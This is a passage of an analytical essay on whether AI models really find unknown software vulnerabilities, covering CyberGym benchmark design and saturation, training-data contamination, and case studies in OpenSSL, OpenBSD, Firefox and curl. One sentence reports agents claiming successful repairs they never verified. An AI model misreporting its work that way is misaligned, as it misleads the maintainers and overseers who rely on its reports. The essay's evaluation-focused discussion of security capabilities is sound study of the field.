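Fort's test on one file doesn't show that cheap models can replace Mythos. He argued that the result carries over to the whole kernel because the scanner treats each file separately. But in a full scan, the FreeBSD flaw would have had to rank above hundreds of other findings before anyone looked at it, and Fort didn't say whether it would have. He published no false-positive rate for the scan and reported no success with the OpenBSD flaw. When he tried the scanner on flaws that AISLE had earlier discovered in OpenSSL, it reliably detected only a handful, and he expected it to miss many of the more complex ones. Vidoc Security, another vendor,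 also got mixed results with larger public models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, but only Opus reproduced the OpenBSD one.

AISLE's commercial system differs from this free scanner. Fort told Axios, for *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), that it combines proprietary models with open ones that AISLE has trained further on its own expertise, so its record can't show what small models do unaided. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that the system matches Mythos at discovery, though not at writing exploits, and tells readers that they need "a good system". AISLE's marketing is even less precise. *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that most of the eight models "recovered the same analysis", which is true of the FreeBSD flaw but not the OpenBSD one.

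### Doubting the ability and doubting the date

By mid-2026 hardly anyone in this dispute, apart from Ottenheimer, doubted that models could find real flaws. Stenberg dismissed the hype but wrote in the same post that AI tools were "significantly better" at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay published on Schneier's blog a month after the Mythos announcement, accepted that the model was really good at finding flaws and added that "so are other models". That remark implies that Anthropic's model is not unique, but it makes Knight's general claim more credible, because a skill that many models share is harder to attribute to one company's publicity.

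It is much less certain that the ability arrived suddenly. Schneier wrote in April that the great change might have just happened, come six months earlier or still be six months away. Fort says Mythos was not a step change in discovery. Several models in his first experiment, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS, came out before autumn 2025, so at least the ability to recognise a flaw in isolated code is older than Song's inflection point.

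Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes fairly gradual progress. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep system found a flaw in the SQLite database that existing fuzzing had missed. In May 2025, the researcher Sean Heelan found a zero-day in the Linux kernel using OpenAI's o3 with no scaffold, getting roughly one real signal for every 50 false ones. More reliable agents followed over the next six months.

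Two sets of measurements suggest a faster change. The security company Forescout found that 55 per cent of the models it tested in 2025 failed basic vulnerability research, and that none did a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. But two tests a year apart can't show whether the improvement was sudden or steady. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos some seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit-writing, and the best models had already saturated every public test of discovery that Epoch AI knew of. So the evidence for a sudden jump is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities, the skill Knight wrote about.

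### What the doubters should expect to see

If the doubters are right, a company using public models and a good scaffold should keep finding serious flaws in the same programs as a company using the newest restricted model, and at a similar cost per flaw. New models should find few additional flaws where earlier AI tools have already searched thoroughly. The number of reported flaws should track spending more closely than model release dates, and it should grow faster than the number that maintainers rate as serious.

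The strongest evidence against this view would come from a controlled comparison. Researchers would give an old and a new model the same scaffold, the same budget and the same heavily tested program, and let each search many times. If the new model repeatedly found serious flaws that the old one missed however often it ran, neither money nor the scaffold could explain the difference. Galea Curmi and Wilde came closest to this design, and their results were mixed. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna found more flaws per run than Claude Opus 5, while 14 per cent of all the flaws were found by only one model.

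## What the benchmark scores measure

A controlled comparison of old and new models needs a good test of discovery, but the only scores in Wired's article came from CyberGym, whose main task is to reproduce a vulnerability from a written description. The best score on that task rose from about 20 per cent in mid-2025 to more than 80 per cent by April 2026. Scores for finding flaws without a description have been lower, though how much lower depends a good deal on what counts as a find.

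### How CyberGym works

Song's group took its 1,507 vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has continuously fuzzed open-source programs since 2016 and has found more than 13,000 flaws. OSS-Fuzz produces an input that triggers each flaw and then checks whether the developers have fixed it. *CyberGym* could therefore use the versions of the program from just before and just after each fix. The median program has about 1,100 files and 387,000 lines of code, and the median fix changed seven lines.

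The agent must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The test runs that input on the old and patched versions of the program. Both contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program and report an error when it misuses memory. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the patched one. The second condition ensures that the agent gets credit only for the flaw that the fix removed. No human or AI grades the attempts, which makes the results more trustworthy than most in this field.

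CyberGym has four levels, and an agent gets more help at each one.

| Level | What the agent receives | The situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code | A search for unknown flaws |
| 1 | The code and a written description of the flaw | A public notice that includes no working trigger |
| 2 | All of that, plus a record of where the program crashed | A detailed bug report |
| 3 | All of that, plus the fix and the patched code | An attacker studying a fix that many users haven't installed |

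The public leaderboard on the *CyberGym* website ranks agents on Level 1 only, and nearly every published score comes from that level. The descriptions are short, with a median of 24 words, but they help the agent a lot. An AI model wrote them from the developers' own notes on each fix, and Song's group excluded flaws whose notes didn't give the approximate location and cause. In one of the paper's examples, the description named the faulty function in an image-handling program and the condition that would trigger the flaw. The agent searched the code for that name, found a sample image among the project's test files, altered it and soon crashed the program.

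The task still takes skill. *CyberGym* cites earlier research in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. An agent has to work out how data travels from the program's entry point to the faulty line, often through several layers of checks. The agents of 2025 did worst on programs that take complicated input. In about two-thirds of the tasks, the known trigger was longer than 100 bytes, and on those the agents succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time.

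### With and without a description

Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning had the best result in the main 2025 experiment, at 17.9 per cent. GPT-5 scored 7.7 per cent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 per cent with extended reasoning, but Song's group tested it on a random sample of 300 tasks. All these agents had the descriptions.

*CyberGym* gives a Level 0 score, which measures success without descriptions, for only one model, GPT-4.1. That score was 3.5 per cent. With descriptions, GPT-4.1 solved 141 of the 1,507 tasks, or 9.4 per cent, so the descriptions nearly tripled its success rate. Comparing the 3.5 per cent with GPT-5's 22.0 per cent would be misleading, because it mixes two models and makes the gap look more than twice as wide.

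The 3.5 per cent figure also understates how often the agent discovers flaws. At Level 0 the agent may look for any flaw, but only the one that the fix removed counts towards the score. If the agent finds a different flaw that is still present in the patched version, the agent's input crashes both versions and the test records a failure.

Some of those "failures" were valuable because the agents accidentally found other problems while trying to reproduce something else. Across all the experiments, 759 inputs crashed a patched program, and 35 of them still crashed the latest release. Song's group traced these 35 to nine or ten unreported flaws, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. Other crashes revealed 17 or 18 incomplete fixes by developers. The paper's totals differ slightly between passages.

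The group then deliberately searched for flaws without an answer key. It gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the current code of 431 projects and asked them to find any they could. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed seven distinct zero-days. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes and 22 confirmed zero-days. The two models had four zero-days in common, so the search found 25 in all.

This is much better evidence for Song's claim about zero-days than the scores Knight quoted. OSS-Fuzz already covered all 431 projects, so the agents found flaws that continuous fuzzing had not yet found. But the yield was low. Even if each of GPT-5's flaws was in a different project, it found something new in only about one project in twenty. When the paper appeared, maintainers had patched ten of the new flaws the group had found, and four had CVE numbers.

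Song's group concluded that CyberGym was a "reliable proxy" for real-world ability because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on the test and in the open search. Agents that are better at reproducing known flaws are probably also better at finding new ones, since both tasks require following data through unfamiliar code. But a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish how closely the skills are related, let alone what an 80 per cent score implies about the chance of finding a new flaw.

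### Old flaws and one kind of error

All the flaws in CyberGym were public before the test existed, so a model's training data might have included them. Song's group checked for this by comparing each model's success rate on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9 per cent of the older flaws and 12.5 per cent of the newer ones. GPT-5 and o4-mini also showed almost no difference. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, but it solved only eight of the newer tasks, so the drop could easily be chance.

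The check is reassuring about models from early 2025 but is of little use for later ones. The newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so a model trained on data from after that month could have seen the fix for every task, which leaves no newer tasks to compare.

Evidence from other tests is mixed. Shi and colleagues ran the same kind of check on CyberGym-E2E, the successor test, which includes some flaws from after the 2025 training cut-offs. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well on old and new flaws, while GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7 per cent on old flaws to 13.0 per cent on new ones, a drop that is again within the range of chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports much larger drops. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working exploits for known flaws in a browser component. Because of concerns that models had already encountered such flaws,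 OpenAI built a new version from vulnerabilities of June to August 2026, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, and writing exploits is a different task from reproducing flaws. Still, drops this large are a good reason to be cautious about scores on old flaws.

CyberGym also covers only one family of errors, the misuse of memory that sanitizers detect, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data. These errors are mainly a problem in C and C++ programs. *CyberGym* justifies this focus by noting that they make up more than 70 per cent of high-severity flaws in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The test leaves out mistakes in a program's logic, weak cryptography and most flaws in web and mobile applications.

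CyberGym includes only flaws that cause a crash, so it could not have included an access flaw like the one Sybil found. A model could score 100 per cent on CyberGym and still be very poor at noticing that a server sends records to the wrong person.

### From 20 per cent to more than 80

The scores rose quickly after the article. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report released with the model, gave a score of 83 per cent from one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved defenders that refuses fewer requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* listed these beside the scores of three other models, including GPT-5.4 and Mythos 5.

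| Model | Level 1 score | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | *CyberGym* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67%, later 74% | Anthropic; Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | OpenAI |

Both companies described the task accurately. OpenAI wrote that CyberGym measures whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic called it "targeted vulnerability reproduction". In a chart caption, however, Anthropic called the skill "detection", which is nearly the same mistake as Wired's.

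The number of attempts can change a score as much as a new model can. Wired reported a score of 30 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the summary of a talk by Song (2025), in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, puts the same model at 67 per cent "with increased trials". Both figures can be right, because the leaderboard counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model had a 30 per cent chance on every task, three attempts would raise its score to 66 per cent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would take more attempts than that. The leaderboard lists the number of attempts, but news reports often leave it out.

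Scaffolds make a similar difference. *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, the security company depthfirst's account of its own agent, reports a score of about 53 per cent after the company built a better working environment and a new architecture. Published results had previously reached about 28 per cent. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported 50 per cent for it. Depthfirst took this as support for its view that system design matters. The result also fits the opposite view, since a new model soon nearly matched the whole engineering effort.

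Changes in how a company runs or grades the test also affect scores. Anthropic first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 67 per cent. Epoch AI now uses 74 per cent for the same model, seven points higher, following a note that Anthropic published with a later model. GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over Mythos 5, the basis of The Decoder's headline, is 1.8 points, or about 27 tasks if both companies ran the full set. That lead is too small to justify ranking one model above the other.

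These problems do not account for the whole rise. Mythos Preview had only one attempt per task, so extra attempts can't explain its score. Depthfirst's new system nearly doubled the score, but Mythos Preview scored more than four times as high as Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic also tested three of its models together, in what should have been similar conditions, and the newest scored 83 per cent, compared with 65 and 67 per cent for its predecessors. Models became far better at reproducing known memory errors between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and much of the improvement probably came from the models themselves.

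### Why the test no longer separates the best models

Epoch AI considers CyberGym "essentially saturated" at a score of 85 per cent. It found that about 5 per cent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so even a perfect agent could not be sure of scoring above 95 per cent. Epoch AI suspects that the true ceiling is lower. The instructions don't make it very clear that the agent must trigger the described flaw and no other, and Anthropic has reported that leading models crash the program at least 95 per cent of the time if any crash counts. Many of the remaining failures are therefore inputs that crash the program by triggering the wrong flaw.

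depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports the same problem from the company's own runs, along with cases in which the description, the fix and the official answer disagreed. It says several companies now claim more than 90 per cent, and warns that the difference between 90 and 95 per cent may show only how well someone has tuned a system to the test. Depthfirst competes on these scores itself, so this is a criticism of a contest in which it had done well.

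Developers have been moving away from CyberGym. In April 2026, Anthropic still considered it more informative than Cybench, the collection of competition puzzles behind Irregular's public evidence, because Mythos Preview had solved each of the 35 Cybench puzzles it was given in all ten attempts. But when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, the system card named five cyber evaluations and CyberGym was not among them. OpenAI also left CyberGym out of its results table for GPT-6 Astra. The numbers Wired used as a sign of rapid progress were out of date within about six months of the article.

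### Discovery, proof and repair together

CyberGym-E2E, which Song's group presented in June 2026, comes much closer to testing the claim that readers took from Wired. Shi and colleagues assembled 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 projects, again from OSS-Fuzz. The agent receives the code and the tools to build and run the program, but no description of the vulnerability. It has to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it and write a fix. The fix must stop the crash without breaking the project's existing tests, which the developers wrote and human experts checked for coverage. Each run had a limit of 90 minutes and $10.

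A run counts as a success no matter which flaw the agent repairs. The researchers checked separately whether the fix stopped the crash that OSS-Fuzz had recorded. For comparison, they gave agents a repair-only task that supplied the crash report and the input that triggers the crash.

| Model | Triggered a flaw | Triggered and repaired a flaw | Repaired the recorded flaw | Repair-only task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
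| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% | 85.8% |

Finding and triggering a flaw was the hard part. An agent that did both nearly always produced a fix that passed the tests, although a small fraction of the fixes only blocked the crash without correcting the underlying mistake.

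GPT-5.4's score depends heavily on what counts as finding a flaw. It scored 79.0 per cent on CyberGym, where it had a description of each flaw. Without descriptions, it triggered some flaw in 67.9 per cent of the programs in CyberGym-E2E, but found and repaired the particular flaw on record in only 22.2 per cent. The two tests use different tasks and budgets, and the last figure may be slightly low because a single mistake can cause several different crashes. Even so, 79 per cent probably overstates GPT-5.4's chance of spotting a given unknown flaw by a factor of about three.

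An attacker may need only one flaw, no matter which, so the 67.9 per cent figure is closer to the attacker's chances. The 22.2 per cent figure is more relevant to a defender who wants to know whether a scan has removed a particular danger. Both figures are likely to be too optimistic for current software, because the programs are old versions that contain at least one known flaw and often several more.

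One passage in the paper describes a typical successful run as starting with keywords from the vulnerability's description, but agents on the full task should not have had that description. If they had followed descriptions throughout, though, most successes should have involved the recorded flaw, whereas for every model fewer than half did. The passage may refer to something else, or a few runs may have had more help than the researchers intended.

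The test also shows rapid progress in discovery itself. The researchers had tried the previous generation of models on the first 615 tasks, with the same limits. GPT-5.2-Codex found and repaired a flaw in 20.7 per cent of them, Gemini 3 Pro in 22.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 19.2 per cent. On the larger set, the next models from Google and Anthropic did about twice as well, and OpenAI's did three times as well. That set might contain easier tasks, and the companies may have improved their scaffolds in the meantime. But all three developers' models improved on a task that supplied no description, as one would expect if Herbert-Voss is right that hacking ability follows from general skill. These results support Song's view of rapid change more strongly than the two scores in the article do.

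Scores depended heavily on the spending limit. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0.4 per cent of tasks with a limit of $1 per task, 11.0 per cent with $5, 19.2 per cent with $10 and 34.1 per cent with no limit. Its successor, Opus 4.6, trailed GPT-5.4 by 28 points under the $10 limit and by about three when the researchers removed the limit for Opus alone. Opus costs more per token, and more than half of Opus 4.5's runs had hit the limit and stopped early. The 28-point gap matters to a buyer with a fixed budget, but it isn't a good measure of what the two models can do.

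Scores also depended on the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6 per cent of tasks in Claude Code and 5.4 per cent in OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold that tended to read whole files when the agent needed only a few lines. Feedback also helped Opus 4.5, whose overall success rate rose from 34.1 to 41.2 per cent when it started its failed tasks again with a summary of what had gone wrong.

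Like its predecessor, CyberGym-E2E covers only memory errors in C and C++ and doesn't penalise false positives. Every program in the benchmark contains a flaw, and an agent may try several wrong ideas before it finds a right one. Maintainers, however, receive reports about programs that may have nothing wrong with them, and Shi and colleagues observed agents claiming successful repairs that they had never verified. An automatic test catches such a claim without human effort, but a volunteer maintainer may spend an afternoon on it. depthfirst wants future tests to report the number of false positives for each confirmed flaw, which would make the scores much more useful to maintainers.

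### Epoch AI's combined index

Because single tests saturate quickly, Epoch AI built the combined index on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. In April 2026, the model reached a level that the trend predicted for late that year. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

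The index helps explain why informed people disagreed about Mythos. Testers had evaluated an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that Project Glasswing's participants received in April. Several popular tests could not show the difference because both models already scored close to the maximum.

Mythos Preview's lead is mostly in building exploits. The largest jumps were on ExploitBench, on ExploitGym, on simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into, and on a set of financial programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. CyberGym is also part of the index but could add little at the top end, because Mythos Preview's score was already close to the maximum. The index also depends on Epoch AI's estimates of the highest possible score on each test. Song's university helped to create ExploitGym as a follow-on to CyberGym. Epoch AI set the maximum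 for ExploitGym at 65 per cent because the test's creators thought that many of the flaws could not lead to a full exploit. It found that the results hardly changed with any maximum of 50 per cent or more.

Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* calls the ability of advanced models to find real vulnerabilities on their own "on trend". This is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, because a model can be well ahead of the trend at turning flaws into exploits while being roughly on trend at finding them. The Forum represents companies that develop these models and have an interest in making progress seem orderly, but its view fits the evidence that older models could already find many flaws.

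In June, the closest thing to an unsaturated test of discovery that Epoch AI could name was a private Anthropic test that outsiders can't repeat. Anthropic regularly runs its models on roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause, from a simple failure up to complete control of the program. According to figures Epoch AI collected, Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5 per cent of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7 per cent and Mythos 5 80 per cent. This suggests that the Mythos models have an advantage in finding flaws as well as exploiting them, though a smaller one than on the exploit tests.

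Scores on newer tests of discovery are already nearing the maximum. In SEC-bench Pro, agents must find and prove flaws in complex software over long runs. GPT-5.5 scored 63.1 per cent on it in June 2026, and OpenAI later reported 79.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a separate test of finding and patching bugs, a model called Wonder led with 80.36 per cent in early November, and the next three models were within about four points of it. Tests of whole attacks are also becoming too easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had yet built.

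## Unknown flaws in heavily tested programs

Between August 2025 and June 2026, AI systems found unknown flaws in the current versions of OpenSSL, OpenBSD, Firefox and curl, which experts and fuzzers had searched for years. Most of the flaws in OpenSSL and curl were minor, but most in Firefox were serious. Finding unknown flaws in such programs is a harder test of Song's claim about zero-days than the benchmarks, which use old versions of programs in which someone has already found a flaw.

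### OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026, about two weeks after Knight's article, OpenSSL published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities that its maintainers had not known about. AISLE says its AI system discovered all of them. *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, OpenSSL's own list of flaws, credits AISLE researchers with all twelve, one of them jointly with someone outside AISLE. AISLE's staff also wrote or helped write five of the fixes.

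OpenSSL rated one flaw high in severity, one moderate and ten low. The high-severity flaw could crash a program and might let an outsider take control of it. Most of the low-severity ones could only cause a crash.

Press coverage stressed the age of the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) reported that some dated back to 1998. According to OpenSSL's lists of affected versions, neither of the two most serious flaws is in version 1.1.1, released in 2018, and the high-severity one goes back only to version 3.0, released in 2021. All the flaws that had survived for decades were therefore among the ten that OpenSSL rated low. AISLE's discovery of the high-severity flaw is still impressive, because reviewers and fuzzers had missed it for more than four years.

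AISLE's share of the discoveries is harder to dismiss. It found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 CVE numbers, according to the company's statement in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* reports that, in three successive security releases, the company found three of four flaws in September 2025, all twelve in January 2026 and five of seven in April 2026. Everyone else examining OpenSSL, with or without AI, found the other three. Nobody knows how hard the others were looking, so AISLE's share is better evidence of its persistence and skill than of how many flaws remained.

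OpenSSL's credits confirm that the flaws were real and who reported them, but not how AISLE found them. AISLE's system also combines several models, so the finds can't be credited to any one of them. The dates give some support to Song's view that the inflection point came in the autumn. AISLE began searching OpenSSL in August 2025 and had three flaws accepted by September, using models available before that autumn. The other twelve discoveries came in the autumn and winter. However, a team that had just become familiar with the code would probably have found more in its second round anyway.

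### OpenBSD

Anthropic's best-known find is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Most of Fort's small models could not explain it even when he showed them the right function. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to crash an OpenBSD machine over a network, but describes no way to take control of the machine. OpenBSD has fixed the flaw. It was the most critical finding from about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

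In June 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a second old flaw in OpenBSD, this one 23 years old. It could give an attacker full control of a machine, which is worse than a crash, but the attacker would already need an ordinary user account there. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the flaw. It must have been in the code during Anthropic's thousand runs, but Anthropic didn't list its several dozen other findings, so there is no way to tell whether Mythos missed it.

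Two companies found flaws of this age within a few months of each other, which is good evidence that models can find what decades of expert review missed. OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their own code, and none of their audits had caught the flaws.

A flaw's age is a poor guide to its danger, though. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers have fuzzed so heavily that there are whole papers on how to do it. Carlini's team judged that the flaw was not critical and would have been difficult to exploit. Some old flaws probably survive because they matter only in unusual circumstances that neither users nor attackers run into.

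Outsiders could check only a small part of what Anthropic claimed. The company said in April that it had found thousands more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, but that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of its potential finds. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic was paying the contractors, and maintainers who know what protections exist elsewhere in a program may be less alarmed, as they were in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study. Still, 89 per cent agreement would be unlikely if most of the reports were wrong.

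### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began working with Anthropic in early 2026, before Mythos was public. Carlini and colleagues say they sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 and that all were real. Mozilla counted 22 security-sensitive bugs from the collaboration among the fixes in Firefox 148. Fixes for some of the 112 may have come in a later release, but many were probably ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, so the result is weaker than it sounds.

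Mozilla wrote in its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) that its own security staff had then found dozens more vulnerabilities. It credited their knowledge of Firefox, so these additional discoveries depended partly on human expertise.

Mythos Preview found far more vulnerabilities. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quoted Mozilla's announcement, which said that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of the model had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A few had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. No other case in this dispute involves so many vulnerabilities with such high severity ratings from the program's own developers.

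TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* quotes Bobby Holley, a senior Mozilla engineer, as saying that the company had long studied the work of the world's best security researchers and that Mythos was "every bit as capable". He added that computers had been "completely incapable of doing this a few months ago".

That is close to what Song and Herbert-Voss had said in January, and Holley is better placed to judge than they were, because his team had to check and fix the flaws. But Mozilla was Anthropic's partner and had early access to the model, which may have made him more generous. His second remark is too strong, because Opus 4.6 had found 22 security bugs in the same browser about two months earlier, and AISLE was finding flaws in OpenSSL in the summer of 2025.

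In its announcement, Mozilla described the model version it used as "early." If that was the version outside testers rated equal to GPT-5.5, then a model no stronger than one OpenAI would soon sell to the public could find most of the 271 flaws.

### The flaw fixed before Pwn2Own

Firefox also provided an accidental test of whether AI systems find the flaws that skilled attackers would use. Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers break into fully updated software on stage for prize money. Two days before the 2026 Berlin contest opened on 14 May, Mozilla released Firefox 150.0.3, which fixed five high-severity flaws. In its advisory, Mozilla (2026) credited one to OpenAI and four to an independent researcher known as ggwhyp.

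OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 found its flaw during safety evaluations, and that the fix led to the withdrawal of five of the six registered Firefox entries. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the contest's organiser, gave a different explanation in Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026). He said that ggwhyp had reported a flaw to Mozilla after the contest turned him away, and that the fix had eliminated other Firefox entries. Both fixes arrived in the same update, so the timing fits either account.

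Contestant Ben Koo, who publishes as kiddo-pwn, wrote that he had built his entry on the flaw OpenAI reported and that the update stopped it from working. For the other four entries, there is no public evidence of a causal link. In the official first-day results, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, Childs (2026) lists two Firefox withdrawals, Koo's and Yoseop Kim's, and gives no reason for either. On the second day, Childs recorded one Firefox attempt, which failed because the contestant ran out of time. The results therefore account for only three of the six entries OpenAI counted. The other three may have dropped out before the contest began, but OpenAI doesn't explain its count.

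The Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* schedule listed a $50,000 prize for Koo's entry. GPT-5.5 had found the same flaw, which a skilled person had judged good enough to win and kept for the contest. That judgment and the size of the prize are better evidence of how serious the flaw was than a severity label.

It also shows that Firefox still had serious flaws after Mythos had searched it. Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, by Koo's count, and none of them fixed the flaw he found. Some or all of the four flaws that ggwhyp reported probably also remained after those fixes. It is unknown whether Mythos would have found these flaws with more runs.

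### curl

The results for curl seemed to show the opposite. Stenberg, its lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received it, so someone who had access ran a scan for him. The model's report of 6 May 2026 listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, but Stenberg's team counted only three, which were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The fourth was a bug with no security consequences.

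The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, and very few were false positives. Stenberg praised the explanations but saw no evidence that Mythos found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier AI tools. He allowed that the model might be a little better and might do better on other programs.

Over the previous eight to ten months, scans by AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. Stenberg thought it natural that Mythos found less, because the earlier tools had "many more and easier bugs to find".

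Epoch AI suggested in June that earlier tools seemed to have already found everything in curl that Mythos could have found. Even if so, curl still contained many flaws, and its next release, later that month, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that AISLE found six of them and that researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. The oldest flaw had been in the code for 25 years. AISLE's six included memory errors (SecurityWeek, 2026), although the conclusion from the Mythos scan seven weeks earlier was that there were none.

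Stenberg then announced on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the project would bring its October release forward because of a high-severity flaw. The project had published only two other flaws of that severity since 2021. He didn't say who had found it, whether they had used AI or when the flaw had entered the code, so the announcement doesn't show whether the Mythos scan missed it.

By early May, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in its whole history. The 22 that Stenberg announced for October brought the total to 237, a rise of about a quarter in five months. That increase fits the idea of a threshold, but curl's team rated only one of the new flaws high severity. Stenberg noted in May that AI tools had so far found more examples of familiar mistakes in curl, but no new kinds of flaw. Mozilla reached the same conclusion about Mythos and Firefox.

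### Why the two results differ

| | curl | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the program | About 178,000 lines | Tens of millions of lines |
| AI searches before Mythos | Three main tools over 8 to 10 months, with 200 to 300 fixes | Claude Opus 4.6 for about two months, with 22 security fixes in one release and dozens later |
| How the Mythos search was done | One scan by a third party | A continuing project by Mozilla and Anthropic |
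| Vulnerabilities found by Mythos | 1 low | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low |
| What the maintainers compared it with | Other AI tools | Elite human researchers |

Much of the gap between the one flaw found in curl and the 271 that Mythos found in Firefox is due to the programs' sizes. If curl had as many flaws per line as Mythos found in Firefox, the scan of curl would have found about two, and the difference between one and two is too small to conclude much from. The calculation is crude, because a browser runs code from any website its user visits, so more of its mistakes are dangerous.

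The difference in severity is stronger evidence that curl was in better shape. All of curl's recent flaws before October were low or medium, regardless of who found them. Its developers have built in many limits and checks that stop common mistakes from becoming dangerous, and Mythos's report mentioned these. But each project rates severity in its own way, so a "high" at Mozilla may not be a "high" at curl.

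The earlier AI scans explain part of the result, because they had already led to fixes for the flaws that were easiest to find. But Firefox had also had an AI search before Mythos, and Mythos still found 271 vulnerabilities there. An earlier search doesn't find every flaw in a large program, and the June release shows that flaws remained even in a small one after searches with three tools and several hundred fixes.

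Effort is at least as good an explanation. Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD to get its headline result, while curl got a single scan of unknown cost from someone outside the project. AISLE (2026) says that Stenberg's post about the lone Mythos flaw then prompted a wave of research on curl. More people searching is a better explanation for the higher number of flaws in the June release than any change in the models, because hardly any time had passed.

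The two verdicts can also both be right. Holley compared Mythos with people and with what computers could do a few months earlier, while Stenberg compared it with other AI tools that he already considered much better than any traditional code analyser. If Mythos is as good as an elite researcher but only slightly better than AISLE's system, both verdicts hold, and the large advance came before Mythos, in the second half of 2025 or the first weeks of 2026.

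A fair test would give Mythos and an older model equal budgets to search the version of curl from summer 2025, before the AI scans began. Researchers could then count how many flaws each model finds among those fixed since then. They would need to rule out memorization, because the fixes are public and recent models may have seen them in training.

### The rise in serious vulnerabilities

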